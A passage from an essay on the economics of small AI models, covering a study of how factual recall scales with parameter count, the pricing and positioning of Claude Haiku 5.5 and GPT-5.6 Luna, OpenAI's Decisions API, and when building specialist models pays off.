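Factual knowledge is an exception. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on 1,400 questions about facts ranging from the well known to the obscure, such as the research field of a little-cited computer scientist. A model can't work out such facts from general principles, so it has to store them. Across 93 open models of known size, scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Newer models scored hardly any higher than older ones of the same size. The share of correct answers rose by 0.13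 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas a trend like the one in density would have added about 1.3 points a month.

Pressure for smaller models therefore seems to remove obscure facts but not general skills. A firm that needs the missing facts can let the model look them up, as Chan and colleagues did with the medical pages.

A mixture-of-experts model can store even obscure facts with little extra arithmetic, though they take up memory. Li found that the total number of parameters predicted such a model's knowledge better than the number it used per token, and only the parameters in use count toward arithmetic under the 2N rule.

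### What firms sell in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell their cheapest models as general-purpose models. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page recommends its small model for classifying and summarizing text, live customer support, voice agents, form filling and simple coding. It also suggests having a larger model plan a job and hand parts of it to Haiku. This resembles the division of labor that Drexler and the Nvidia researchers describe, except that the same general model can do all the delegated work.

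Luna is the smallest and cheapest tier of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* page describes a model for "cost-sensitive, high-volume workloads" that accepts text and images and can take in about a million tokens at once. According to *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, OpenAI trained Sol and Luna, the cheaper models in the next generation, with methods similar to those it used for its flagship, Astra, to offer the same advances in professional work, coding and computer use at a lower price.

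Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, writes that the right question is how much intelligence the result requires, how quickly and at what cost, and "not which model belongs to which task" (quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra*). OpenAI has an obvious reason to take this view, since it sells general models. Still, the view matches what both companies sell, which is one broad set of abilities at several levels of quality and price.

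OpenAI's Decisions API, which became generally available in October 2026, is the closest thing to one of Drexler's bounded services. Software can use it to check conditions, choose from fixed options or score something against a rubric. According to OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), the company built the service with GPT-6 Luna, and it answers up to ten times faster than Luna does through the usual interface. The service limits what customers can ask for, but the underlying model is still general, and short, fixed answers save computation whatever else that model can do.

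Prices have fallen quickly without any loss of breadth. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* that the small model matched Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model from five months earlier, at coding for a third of the cost. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Luna scored 84.0% on a test of searching the web for obscure facts, at a cost of $1.33. Three months earlier, GPT-5.5 had scored 84.4% at a cost of $33.27. These are the companies' own comparisons on tests they chose, but a 25-fold difference would still be large even if the figures were off by a wide margin.

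Three weeks after releasing Luna, OpenAI cut its price by another 80%, to 20 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI had made its serving systems more efficient and was also under pressure from cheaper Chinese models. Willison (2026), in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*, quotes OpenAI as saying it used another of its models to improve load balancing and the forward pass. That model found calculations the system could do in advance or skip, and ways to keep chips from sitting idle. Changes like these make every ability cheaper to run and give the firm no reason to remove any.

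Low prices also reduce what a firm can save by using a specialist. Haiku 5.5 costs 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. A service that reads ten billion tokens and writes one billion each month would pay $1,500 a month. Replacing Haiku with a specialist that cost nothing to run would save only that amount, which wouldn't pay for much of an engineer's time. A service a thousand times as large could save up to $1.5 million a month, enough to pay for a team. The case for specialists is therefore strongest for very large users and for those with another reason to run their own models, such as privacy or a device with little memory.

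Vendors' price lists leave out the specialist models that firms build for themselves from open models, so they understate how common specialists are. The competition that lowers the price of general models also gives firms better open models to specialize. But a firm that fine-tunes an open model and stops when the service works has no financial reason to check which other abilities remain. It would need another reason to remove them, such as safety, or a computing price set above the market price, as Drexler suggested.
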